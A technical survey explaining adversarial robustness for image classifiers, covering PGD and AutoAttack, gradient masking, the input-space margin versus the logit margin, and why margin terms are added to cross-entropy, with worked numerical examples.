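# Margin maximisation for adversarial robustness: input-space margins and hybrid cross-entropy losses

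## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and how robustness is measured

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the constants in these operations, called parameters, using labelled examples. A trained network can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still mislabel copies of them that someone has altered too slightly to see. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep the right label under such alterations. Margin maximisation is a family of training methods that improve robustness by increasing the distance between each training image and the nearest image that the network would label differently.

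### Logits, cross-entropy and gradient descent

For an input x and K possible classes, the network computes K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, one per class. The literature calls them logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Training also needs a number for how bad a prediction was, given the true class y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability:

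CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The loss is close to zero when p_y is close to one, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that multiplying every logit by the same positive constant changes the loss, even though the predicted class stays the same. Scaling up the logits can therefore reduce the loss on a correctly classified image to almost any small value.

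L(θ, x, y) denotes the loss as a function of the parameters θ. Its gradient with respect to θ is the list of partial derivatives, one per parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent computes the average gradient over a small batch of images and moves θ a short step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the step length. Training takes many thousands of these steps.

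### Small changes to the input

An attacker can apply the same calculus to the input by holding θ fixed, differentiating the loss with respect to x, and changing the pixels to increase the loss. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a deliberately chosen change, invisible to a person, could alter a network's prediction. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The change is the perturbation, δ, so the network receives x + δ.

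Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use. The permitted inputs form a cube around x under ℓ∞ and a ball under ℓ2.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Files store these numbers as integers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. This lets the attacker raise or lower each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 on the original scale, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The rescaled values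 must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

For ℓ2 on the same dataset, Croce and Hein use a budget of 0.5, which allows quite different perturbations. An attacker can shift a single number by half its range if all the others stay fixed, but cannot move every number by 8/255, because that perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over the budget.

Changing each number in an image by only 8/255 can be enough to change its label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute this to the number of pixels, and a linear model shows the effect. Suppose there are two classes, and the gap between the true class's logit and the other one is w·x + b, where w holds one weight per number in the image x. Suppose also that all 3,072 weights are either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the gap for some image is 0.9, so the model labels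 it correctly. The attacker lowers each number with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each number with a negative weight by the same amount. (Assume that none of them is near 0 or 1.) Each change reduces the gap by about 0.0003. Together, the 3,072 changes reduce it by about 0.96, to about −0.06, which flips the label.

In general, the largest possible drop under an ℓ∞ budget is ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down by 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel, and the gap typically moves by less than 0.02.

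Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same approach to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each input value by ε in the direction of the corresponding sign.

### Adversarial training and its inner attack

If ordinary training leaves a network open to such changes, one remedy is to train on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

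min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on this worst-case loss. With cross-entropy, a true inner maximum below log 2 (about 0.69) means the right class keeps more than half the probability everywhere within the budget, so no permitted perturbation can change the predicted label.

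The training loop attacks each image in a batch using the current parameters, then takes a normal gradient step on the attacked images instead of the originals. This is justified by Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation. It states that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient of the function at the point where the maximum occurs, so there is no need to differentiate through the attack. Common networks do not meet these conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues use the rule anyway because the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

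Their inner attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, takes steps that increase the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, it runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the cube of permitted inputs around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Clip every number so that it lies within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
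5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Step 3 uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason as in the linear example. Over a cube, a linear function is largest at a corner, where every entry has moved as far as it can. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

Mądry and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 with seven rounds, a step of two pixel levels and a budget of eight. Each round adds a forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

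### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image that the network mislabels without any attack counts as a failure in both, so robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy.

Finding one adversarial example within the perturbation budget proves that a classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed search may only mean that the attack was too weak. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack overestimates it. Croce and Hein identify two weaknesses in PGD, its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. To address them, they propose AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning for the network being tested.

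- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It begins with a step of 2ε and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point that it has found.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is minus the gap between the true logit and the largest other logit, over the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit. Any common scaling of the logits cancels out. The targeted version adjusts the denominator a little and aims at one wrong class at a time, for the nine strongest candidates, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
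- Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. To do so it repeatedly treats the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the true class ties with the strongest other class, as if it were flat. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds fits within ε.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, looks only at the network's outputs, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

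An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein combine the attacks because some classifiers resist one type almost completely but are vulnerable to another. Even when two attacks reduce accuracy by similar amounts, they often succeed on different images, so accuracy against both together is lower than against either alone. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) describe AutoAttack as the standard benchmark for robustness and also report APGD-CE separately.

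### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises when gradients fail to guide the attack to adversarial inputs that still exist nearby. Rescaling the linear classifier above is enough to cause it. Multiplying both logits by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged, and the same perturbation of 8/255 still flips the label. But the gap for the example image is now 900, so the probability of the wrong class is about exp(−900), which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy contains that probability as a factor, so it becomes zero too. The sign of the gradient in step 3 of PGD is then also zero, so the input stays where it started and the attack fails.

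Large logits can arise unintentionally. If a training loss falls as the logit gap widens, the network can lower the loss by scaling up all its logits, so masking is a particular worry for losses that work on logits. Scaling the logits does not change the ratio in APGD-DLR, and Square Attack is unaffected because it never uses a gradient. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) mentions another way around masking, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on their own network and uses them against the target. A network that scores well under APGD-CE but badly under the full ensemble has probably masked its gradients.

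### From a fixed budget to a distance

Adversarial training and robust accuracy both use a preset ε and concern whether a classifier keeps the correct label under perturbations up to that size. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue that this value is largely arbitrary. Training with too small an ε leaves the network without robustness, while too large an ε reduces its accuracy. Images also differ in how ambiguous they are, so a single ε is unlikely to suit all of them.

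The alternative is to measure how far each input is from a change of label, without fixing ε in advance. This distance is the input margin R. In the linear example, R is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.9/30.72, or about 0.029 (7.5/255). The image therefore fails a test at 8/255 and passes one at 7/255, but neither result shows how close it is to the threshold. An image with a gap of 3 under the same classifier would have a margin of about 25/255, yet both images pass the test at 7/255. For a deep network, no such simple division gives R exactly.

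## The two margins: distance in input space and gap between logits

The gap and the distance in that example both have exact definitions that apply to any classifier. For an input x with true class y, the logit margin is

φ(x) = z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x)

which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. The network predicts y when φ(x) is positive and some other class when φ(x) is negative. When φ(x) = 0, the true class ties with the strongest other class, so the decision boundary is the set of inputs where φ equals zero. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) use this set to define the input margin of a correctly classified input:

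R(x) = min ‖x̂ − x‖_p over all x̂ with φ(x̂) = 0

The subscript p stands for the chosen norm, such as 2 or ∞. The x̂ that achieves the minimum is the closest boundary point. The boundary depends on the true class. For a photograph of a truck, an input where "cat" and "dog" tie for the highest logit lies on the boundary only if "truck" ties with them.

One forward pass through the network gives φ, but computing R requires a search over the inputs around x, and an exact search is generally intractable for deep networks.

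### Why R is a guarantee

No perturbation shorter than R can change a correct prediction. The proof requires only that φ is continuous, which holds for standard networks because they are compositions of continuous operations.

No perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < R(x) can make a correctly classified x lose its label. If one did, we would have φ(x) > 0 and φ(x + δ) ≤ 0, so φ would equal zero at some point x + tδ on the straight line between them, with t between 0 and 1. That point would lie on the decision boundary at distance t‖δ‖ < R(x) from x, which is impossible because R(x) is the smallest distance from x to the boundary.

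At distance R the guarantee ends, because the closest boundary point is already a tie. If a tie counts as a failure, the true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose R exceeds ε. (The definition ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The nearest *valid* adversarial image may therefore lie farther away than R, but never closer.)

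### Inputs that the network already gets wrong

The definition above covers only correct predictions, and papers differ in how they treat misclassified inputs. Ding and colleagues define the margin as the length of the shortest perturbation after which the model misclassifies the input. An input that is already misclassified needs no perturbation, so its margin is zero. Xu and colleagues leave R undefined for such inputs.

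In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) in effect give misclassified inputs a negative distance, so the training penalty grows with an input's distance from the correct side. In *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) describe an earlier method of theirs that also treats the two cases separately, pushing correctly classified inputs away from the boundary and pulling misclassified ones towards the boundary with their true class.

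In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) ignore the true label and measure the distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's prediction changes. This distance is positive whether or not the prediction is correct. Suppose a two-class model misclassifies an image that lies 3/255 from the decision boundary. The image's margin is 0 for Ding and colleagues, −3/255 under Elsayed and colleagues' sign convention, and +3/255 for Ngnawé and colleagues, while Xu and colleagues do not define a margin for it.

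These conventions agree on correctly classified inputs. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that counting an attack's successes by changed predictions or by wrong labels also gives the same result on those inputs. The choice of convention matters when computing robust accuracy from a list of margins. Ding and colleagues' convention only requires counting the margins above ε, but if the margin is the distance to a change of prediction, the count must also leave out images that the network mislabels from the start.

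### The exact distance for a linear classifier

For two classes and a linear classifier, φ(x) = w·x + b, and R has a closed form. It uses the dual norm, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. For a correctly classified x,

R(x) = φ(x) / ‖w‖_q

The vector w is also the gradient of φ with respect to x, so R is the logit margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient.

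A perturbation δ must satisfy w·δ = −φ(x) to reach the boundary. Hölder's inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, so any δ that reaches the boundary has length ‖δ‖_p of at least φ(x)/‖w‖_q.

For both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, some δ of exactly that length reaches the boundary. For ℓ2, it is −φ(x)w/‖w‖₂², which is perpendicular to the boundary. For ℓ∞, the attacker moves every entry by the same amount, φ(x)/‖w‖₁, against the sign of its weight. This is the sign step of the fast gradient sign method, scaled to just reach the boundary.

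Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The logit margin is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The ℓ2 norm of w is 5, so the ℓ2 distance is 20/5 = 4, and the closest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). The ℓ1 norm of w is 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 20/7, or about 2.86. Lowering both coordinates of x by that amount gives (1/7, 8/7), which is on the boundary because 3/7 + 32/7 − 5 = 0.

Multiplying w and b by ten raises the logit margin to 200, but it also raises the norms of w to 50 and 70, so the distances are still 4 and 20/7. A training method that rewards a large φ can therefore improve its objective on this classifier without making it more robust.

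With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector, and the formula applies to each wrong class separately. R is the smallest of the results:

R(x) = min over j ≠ y of (z_y(x) − z_j(x)) / ‖w_y − w_j‖_q

The wrong class with the nearest boundary may not have the second-largest logit. If one class trails the top logit by 1 and its weight difference has a norm of 1, its boundary is at distance 1. If another trails by 2 but its weight difference has a norm of 4, its boundary is at distance 0.5. Here φ is 1, the logit gap to the first class, even though the second class is nearer.

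Elsayed and colleagues use the same formula for deep networks, with the gradients at x in place of the weights. The result, called the linearised margin, is only an estimate because the gradients vary with the input.

### The link to the support vector machine

The support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier from the 1990s, maximises the smallest such distance in the training set, measured in the ℓ2 norm. Rescaling w and b together doesn't change any distance, so we can fix the scale by requiring the smallest gap in the training set to equal 1. The smallest distance is then 1/‖w‖₂, and maximising it means finding the shortest w that gives every training example a gap of at least 1. Elsayed and colleagues show that their distance formula matches the SVM's when the classifier is linear.

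In an SVM, "the margin" is one number for the whole dataset, set by the examples nearest the boundary. R is a separate number for each input, so a training method needs a rule for combining the values. Yan and colleagues analyse a linear classifier that maximises the sum of all the distances instead of the smallest. If the training data are linearly separable and both classes have the same number of examples, the best w points from the mean of one class to the mean of the other. Every example then has the same influence on w, however far it lies from the boundary, and the few examples near the boundary may end up with very small margins.

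### The soft logit margin

The maximum in φ causes trouble in training. When the strongest wrong class changes from one class to another, the gradient of φ jumps, and Ding and colleagues found in practice that this made the gradients unstable. The maximum also ignores every wrong class except the strongest. A common remedy is to smooth it. Xu and colleagues define the soft logit margin with a temperature β > 0:

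Φ(x; β) = z_y(x) − (1/β) log Σ_{j≠y} exp(β z_j(x))

Ding and colleagues use the same expression with β = 1 and the opposite sign, as a loss.

To see how close Φ is to φ, let m be the largest wrong logit. The sum contains K − 1 terms, one of which is exp(βm), and no term is larger. The sum therefore lies between exp(βm) and (K − 1) exp(βm). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

φ(x) − log(K − 1)/β ≤ Φ(x; β) ≤ φ(x)

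For ten classes, the gap is at most log 9, or about 2.20, at β = 1. At β = 5, the value Xu and colleagues use, it is at most 0.44. The gap is largest when all the wrong logits are equal, and it is close to zero when one wrong logit is much larger than the others.

The soft decision boundary is the set where Φ = 0, and the distance to it never exceeds the exact margin R. Suppose Φ(x) is positive, and consider the straight line from x to the closest point of the exact boundary. At that point φ = 0, so Φ is zero or negative, and it must have reached zero there or earlier on the line. So if a network's soft margin on an image is 6/255, its exact margin on that image is at least 6/255.

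The drawback of this safety is that the soft logit margin Φ can be negative for an uncertain image that is classified correctly. Suppose the true logit is 2 and the nine others are 0. The prediction is correct, with φ = 2, but at β = 1, Φ is 2 − 2.20 = −0.20, so the image lies outside the soft boundary. At β = 1, Φ is positive only when the true class has more than half the probability, and here it has about 45 per cent. At β = 5, Φ is 1.56, so the image lies inside the soft boundary.

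A network can lengthen its soft margins by scaling up its logits, which leaves the exact boundary unchanged. Multiplying all the logits by a constant moves the soft boundary in the same way as multiplying β by that constant. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that increasing the soft margins will also increase the exact margins is therefore too strong. The gain from scaling is limited, because the soft margin can never exceed R, and it is small when β is already large.

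### Measuring R in a deep network

If the model misclassifies an input at distance d from x, then R(x) ≤ d. Attacks that search for the shortest successful perturbation therefore give upper bounds on R, which are tight only if the perturbation they find is close to the shortest.

DeepFool, which Yan and colleagues build on, repeats the linear calculation. At the current point x′, it computes φ and its gradient, treats φ as linear, and moves to where the linear version reaches zero. For ℓ2 the step is

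−φ(x′) ∇φ(x′) / ‖∇φ(x′)‖₂²

It stops as soon as the prediction changes and takes the total displacement as its estimate of R. Yan and colleagues report that it takes about one to three steps on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and three to six on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

A one-dimensional example shows why the estimate can be too large. Let φ(x) = 4 − x² and start from x = 1. The boundary is at x = 2, so R = 1. At the start φ is 3 and its slope is −2, so DeepFool moves by 1.5 to x = 2.5. The label has changed there, so the attack stops with an estimate of 1.5. If it kept going, the next two steps would reach 2.05 and then about 2.0006.

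FAB, from AutoAttack, does continue in this way, with a bias towards the original input, so it ends on a boundary point close to x. Xu and colleagues find that it reliably reaches a *locally* closest boundary point if it runs for enough iterations. Another part of the boundary may still be closer. Each iteration also requires a linear approximation for every wrong class, so the amount of computation grows with the number of classes. Ding and colleagues name another option, the Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) attack, which adjusts the perturbation's direction and length separately.

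A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial input exists within some radius, and programs called verifiers search for one. Exact verifiers settle the question given enough time, but Ngnawé and colleagues put their practical limit at about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. Faster verifiers replace the network with a simpler outer approximation, so they may fail to certify an image that is robust, and they also scale poorly to large networks. Another lower bound is φ/L, where the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast φ can change. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews ways to train with such bounds.

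For large image classifiers, then, a reported "margin" is usually an upper bound from an attack.

### Does φ rank inputs as R does?

R takes a lot of computation and φ takes almost none, so some methods use φ as a proxy for R to find the images that lie closest to the boundary. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) treats a small φ as a sign that an image lies near the boundary, gives such images more weight, and saves computation by running the inner attack only on a selected subset. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the logit margin as a common score for this kind of selection.

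In a linear classifier with two classes, ranking inputs by logit gap φ also ranks them by distance R to the boundary, because R is φ divided by ‖w‖_q, which is the same for every input. In a deep network the two rankings can differ. An image with φ = 2 where the logits change slowly can be farther from the boundary than an image with φ = 5 where they change fast. Xu and colleagues object to logit-based weighting for this reason. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a small Lipschitz constant L does not guarantee that the rankings agree, because it only caps φ at L times R. With L = 1, an image with R = 2 and φ = 1.5 has a larger logit gap than one with R = 5 and φ = 0.5, but is closer to the boundary.

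Ngnawé and colleagues measured how often the ranking holds. They call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the larger R also has the larger φ. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some cut-off on φ separates the images with R ≤ ε from the rest, so that φ can replace R as a detector of non-robust images.

If φ and R rank even two images in opposite orders, then at some ε no cut-off on φ separates the robust images from the non-robust ones. Suppose image A has φ = 1 and R = 6/255, and image B has φ = 2 and R = 3/255. At ε = 4/255 only B is non-robust, but any cut-off on φ high enough to include B also includes A. If φ and R rank all the images in the same order, the φ of the non-robust image with the largest R works as a cut-off.

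They took 32 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They ran FAB on all 10,000 test images with no limit on the distance, and compared its estimates of R with φ, which they computed for the predicted class.

As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated R above 8/255 with AutoAttack's robust accuracy. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This supports the estimates around 8/255, but it is weaker evidence for the order of images much closer to the boundary or much farther away.

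Their measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of all image pairs that φ and R put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means that about 87 per cent of pairs agree. The last column of the table gives the share of robust images that a cut-off on φ wrongly flags when it catches 95 per cent of the non-robust ones. Robustness here is judged at a fixed ε, which is 8/255 for the 32 networks, 0.5 for the ℓ2 networks and 4/255 for ImageNet.

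| Networks | Number | Kendall's τ | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, without the two exceptions | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training | 1 | 0.28 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) | 1 | 0.43 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 6% to 22% |
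| ImageNet, ℓ∞ (1,000 images) | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 25% to 36% |

In most of these networks φ ranks images well, though a cut-off on it still produces many false alarms. The exceptions are MMA (Ding and colleagues) and DyART (Xu and colleagues), which both train directly for the input margin. For the MMA network, φ and R put only 64 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

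Weak robustness does not explain this, since the DyART network has the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 on CIFAR-10. Ngnawé and colleagues also computed the exact distance to the boundary in the space of features, which are the inputs to the last, linear layer, using the linear formula with the dual norm. This raised τ only to 0.32 for MMA and 0.45 for DyART, so most of the distortion arises in the earlier layers. They suggest that consistency holds when those layers preserve distances towards the boundary up to a constant factor, but they do not test why these two networks differ.

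Both methods use a separate distance for each image, while most of the others use a fixed ε, and this may be part of the reason. The evidence is weak, however, because there is only one network per method. Also, an MMA network trained for ℓ2 reaches a τ of 0.66, which is the lowest in its group but not far below the rest.

The features of the two exceptional networks hold more information about R than φ captures. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict R from the features, using 5,000 training images with measured margins. Its predictions raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.62 for DyART.

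A high τ concerns the order of images within one trained network, and φ cannot be compared between networks in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the cut-off that catches 95 per cent of the images with R ≤ 8/255 is φ = 11.0 for a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, and φ = 1.2 for one with the same architecture but a different training method. The study covers only networks that had already been robustly trained. It gives no reason to expect that raising φ during training will raise R, because training can change the relation between them.

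## Why cross-entropy is combined with a margin term

Most margin-maximisation methods train on a hybrid loss, which adds a margin term to cross-entropy. Brooks and colleagues give the general form:

L(x, y) = CE(x, y) + λ · MM(γ, R(x))

The cross-entropy CE falls as the network gives the true class a higher probability. The margin term MM falls as the input margin R grows, until R reaches the margin threshold γ, beyond which the example no longer contributes to the term. The weight λ sets how much the margin term counts. A simple choice for MM is max(0, γ − R), which Elsayed and colleagues use with an estimate of R.

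### Where cross-entropy stops helping

With two classes, the cross-entropy of an example depends only on its logit margin φ:

CE = log(1 + exp(−φ))

As φ rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + exp(φ)), which is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class.

| φ | Loss | Rate at which the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
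| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |

With more classes, the same formula holds if the soft logit margin Φ at β = 1 replaces φ. In both cases, the loss depends only on the logits at x, not on how fast they change around x.

An image can therefore have a tiny loss and still lie close to the boundary. Suppose a linear classifier gives an image φ = 5, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 250. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 5/250 = 0.02, or about 5/255, so an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can change the predicted label. But the image has little influence on training, because the gradient of its loss with respect to φ is about 75 times smaller than at φ = 0.

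The other weakness is that rescaling the logits lowers the loss without moving the boundary. Multiplying all the logits by ten, for example, cuts the loss of an image with φ = 2 from 0.127 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Further rescaling can always lower the loss more. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove that the loss has no finite minimiser. It is above zero for any finite logits and approaches zero only as the true class's lead over every other class grows without limit. They state this for cross-entropy on adversarial inputs, so it applies to adversarial training, and the proof works unchanged for ordinary inputs.

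Their remedy is to train the network to match the probabilities of a second, already robust network instead of the hard label. This gives the logits a finite target. If the second network assigns 0.9 to one class and 0.05 to another, the loss is lowest when those two logits differ by log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9.

In practice, training with cross-entropy alone gives no measurable robustness at the usual budget of 8/255. Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard image network, this way on CIFAR-10. It reached 89.24 per cent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy under APGD-CE at that budget.

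### The case that cross-entropy maximises a margin by itself

A serious theoretical argument against adding a margin term is that cross-entropy may already maximise margins. Elsayed and colleagues mention an earlier claim that it does not, but also a proof that it does for linear classifiers.

The proof is due to Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They consider a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term b, trained by gradient descent on data that some such classifier can separate perfectly. The step size must be small enough, but the starting point can be anything. After t steps the weights are

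w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

where ŵ is the SVM solution, the shortest vector that gives every training example a φ of at least 1. The length of w(t) grows for ever, but its direction converges to that of ŵ. In this limit, the classifier has the SVM's maximum ℓ2 margin. Nothing in the loss asks for this, so researchers call it an implicit bias of gradient descent.

This happens because of the same fading influence that looked like a weakness above. Once all the examples are classified correctly, each one's influence on the gradient is roughly proportional to exp(−φ). Suppose two examples are at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. If w has length 1, the nearer example has e, or about 2.7, times the influence of the farther one. If w has length 10, their logit margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. As the weights grow, the nearest examples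 come to determine the direction of w almost alone, as they do in an SVM.

Training with cross-entropy approaches the best possible margin very slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the shortfall from that margin has shrunk only like 1/log t. Halving the shortfall therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly an increase in the norm of the weights, with a slow rotation of their direction.

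Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. But the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because larger weights make the network assign higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers. They did not measure robustness.

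Even in the linear case, the theorem concerns the ℓ2 distance, while most robustness tests use ℓ∞. The classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin can have a much smaller ℓ∞ margin than another classifier. Suppose an input has one entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.2, and the only other training example is its negative, from the other class. The classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin has w equal to the input itself. Its ℓ2 margin is √5, but its ℓ∞ margin is only 5/21, or about 0.24. A classifier that uses only the first entry has an ℓ∞ margin of 1.

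The norm depends on the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises the margin measured in ℓ∞ distance, which has the ℓ1 norm of the weights in its denominator. In their experiment, Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, did not converge to the ℓ2 maximum-margin solution. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) extends the analysis to steepest descent in other norms.

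### From linear classifiers to networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the argument to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a constant c multiplies its logits by c^k for some fixed k. Common networks without bias terms are homogeneous if they are built from ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. For these networks, k is the number of layers.

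The theorem concerns the normalised margin, which is the smallest φ in the training set divided by ‖θ‖^k. Pure rescaling cannot improve it. Doubling every parameter of a three-layer network multiplies both φ and ‖θ‖³ by eight. Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss is low enough for every training example to be correct, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The direction of θ also tends towards solutions of this problem:

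minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to φ ≥ 1 on every training example

These are solutions only in the sense that they satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best θ satisfies but other points may too. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies other optimisers in the same framework, where the margin is again relative to a norm of the parameters.

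In a linear classifier with two classes, φ/‖w‖₂ is a distance in input space, but the normalised margin φ/‖θ‖^k of a deep network is not, because ‖θ‖ does not determine how fast the logits change around a particular image. Lyu and Li show that the input-space margin R is at least the normalised margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the network with θ scaled to length 1. A larger normalised margin therefore guarantees a larger R only if that constant does not grow with it.

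Lyu and Li tested the link between normalised margin and robustness on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a convolutional network and a learning rate that rose as the loss fell. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the loss fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸⁸², which required special arithmetic to compute. The normalised margin grew about 21-fold, and accuracy under an ℓ2 attack improved noticeably on both training and test images. Most of that improvement came by epoch 935. After that, the normalised margin grew by a further factor of 2.6, but robustness improved only marginally, and at some attack budgets not at all. They suggest that the Lipschitz constant may have changed during training.

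### When the implicit margin works against robustness

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that the two kinds of margin can conflict. They study two-layer ReLU networks with biases that classify inputs by the sign of a single output. The training inputs have d entries and length √d, and are nearly orthogonal to one another. Their setup allows at most about d/3 training inputs if these are exactly orthogonal, and fewer if they are correlated.

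Under these assumptions, for every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a single perturbation flips the predicted label of every training example when it is subtracted from the examples of one class and added to those of the other. If both classes have a fixed share of the m examples, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most a constant times √(d/m). But there is another network that labels the same data correctly and keeps its predictions unchanged under every perturbation of length up to a fixed fraction of √d.

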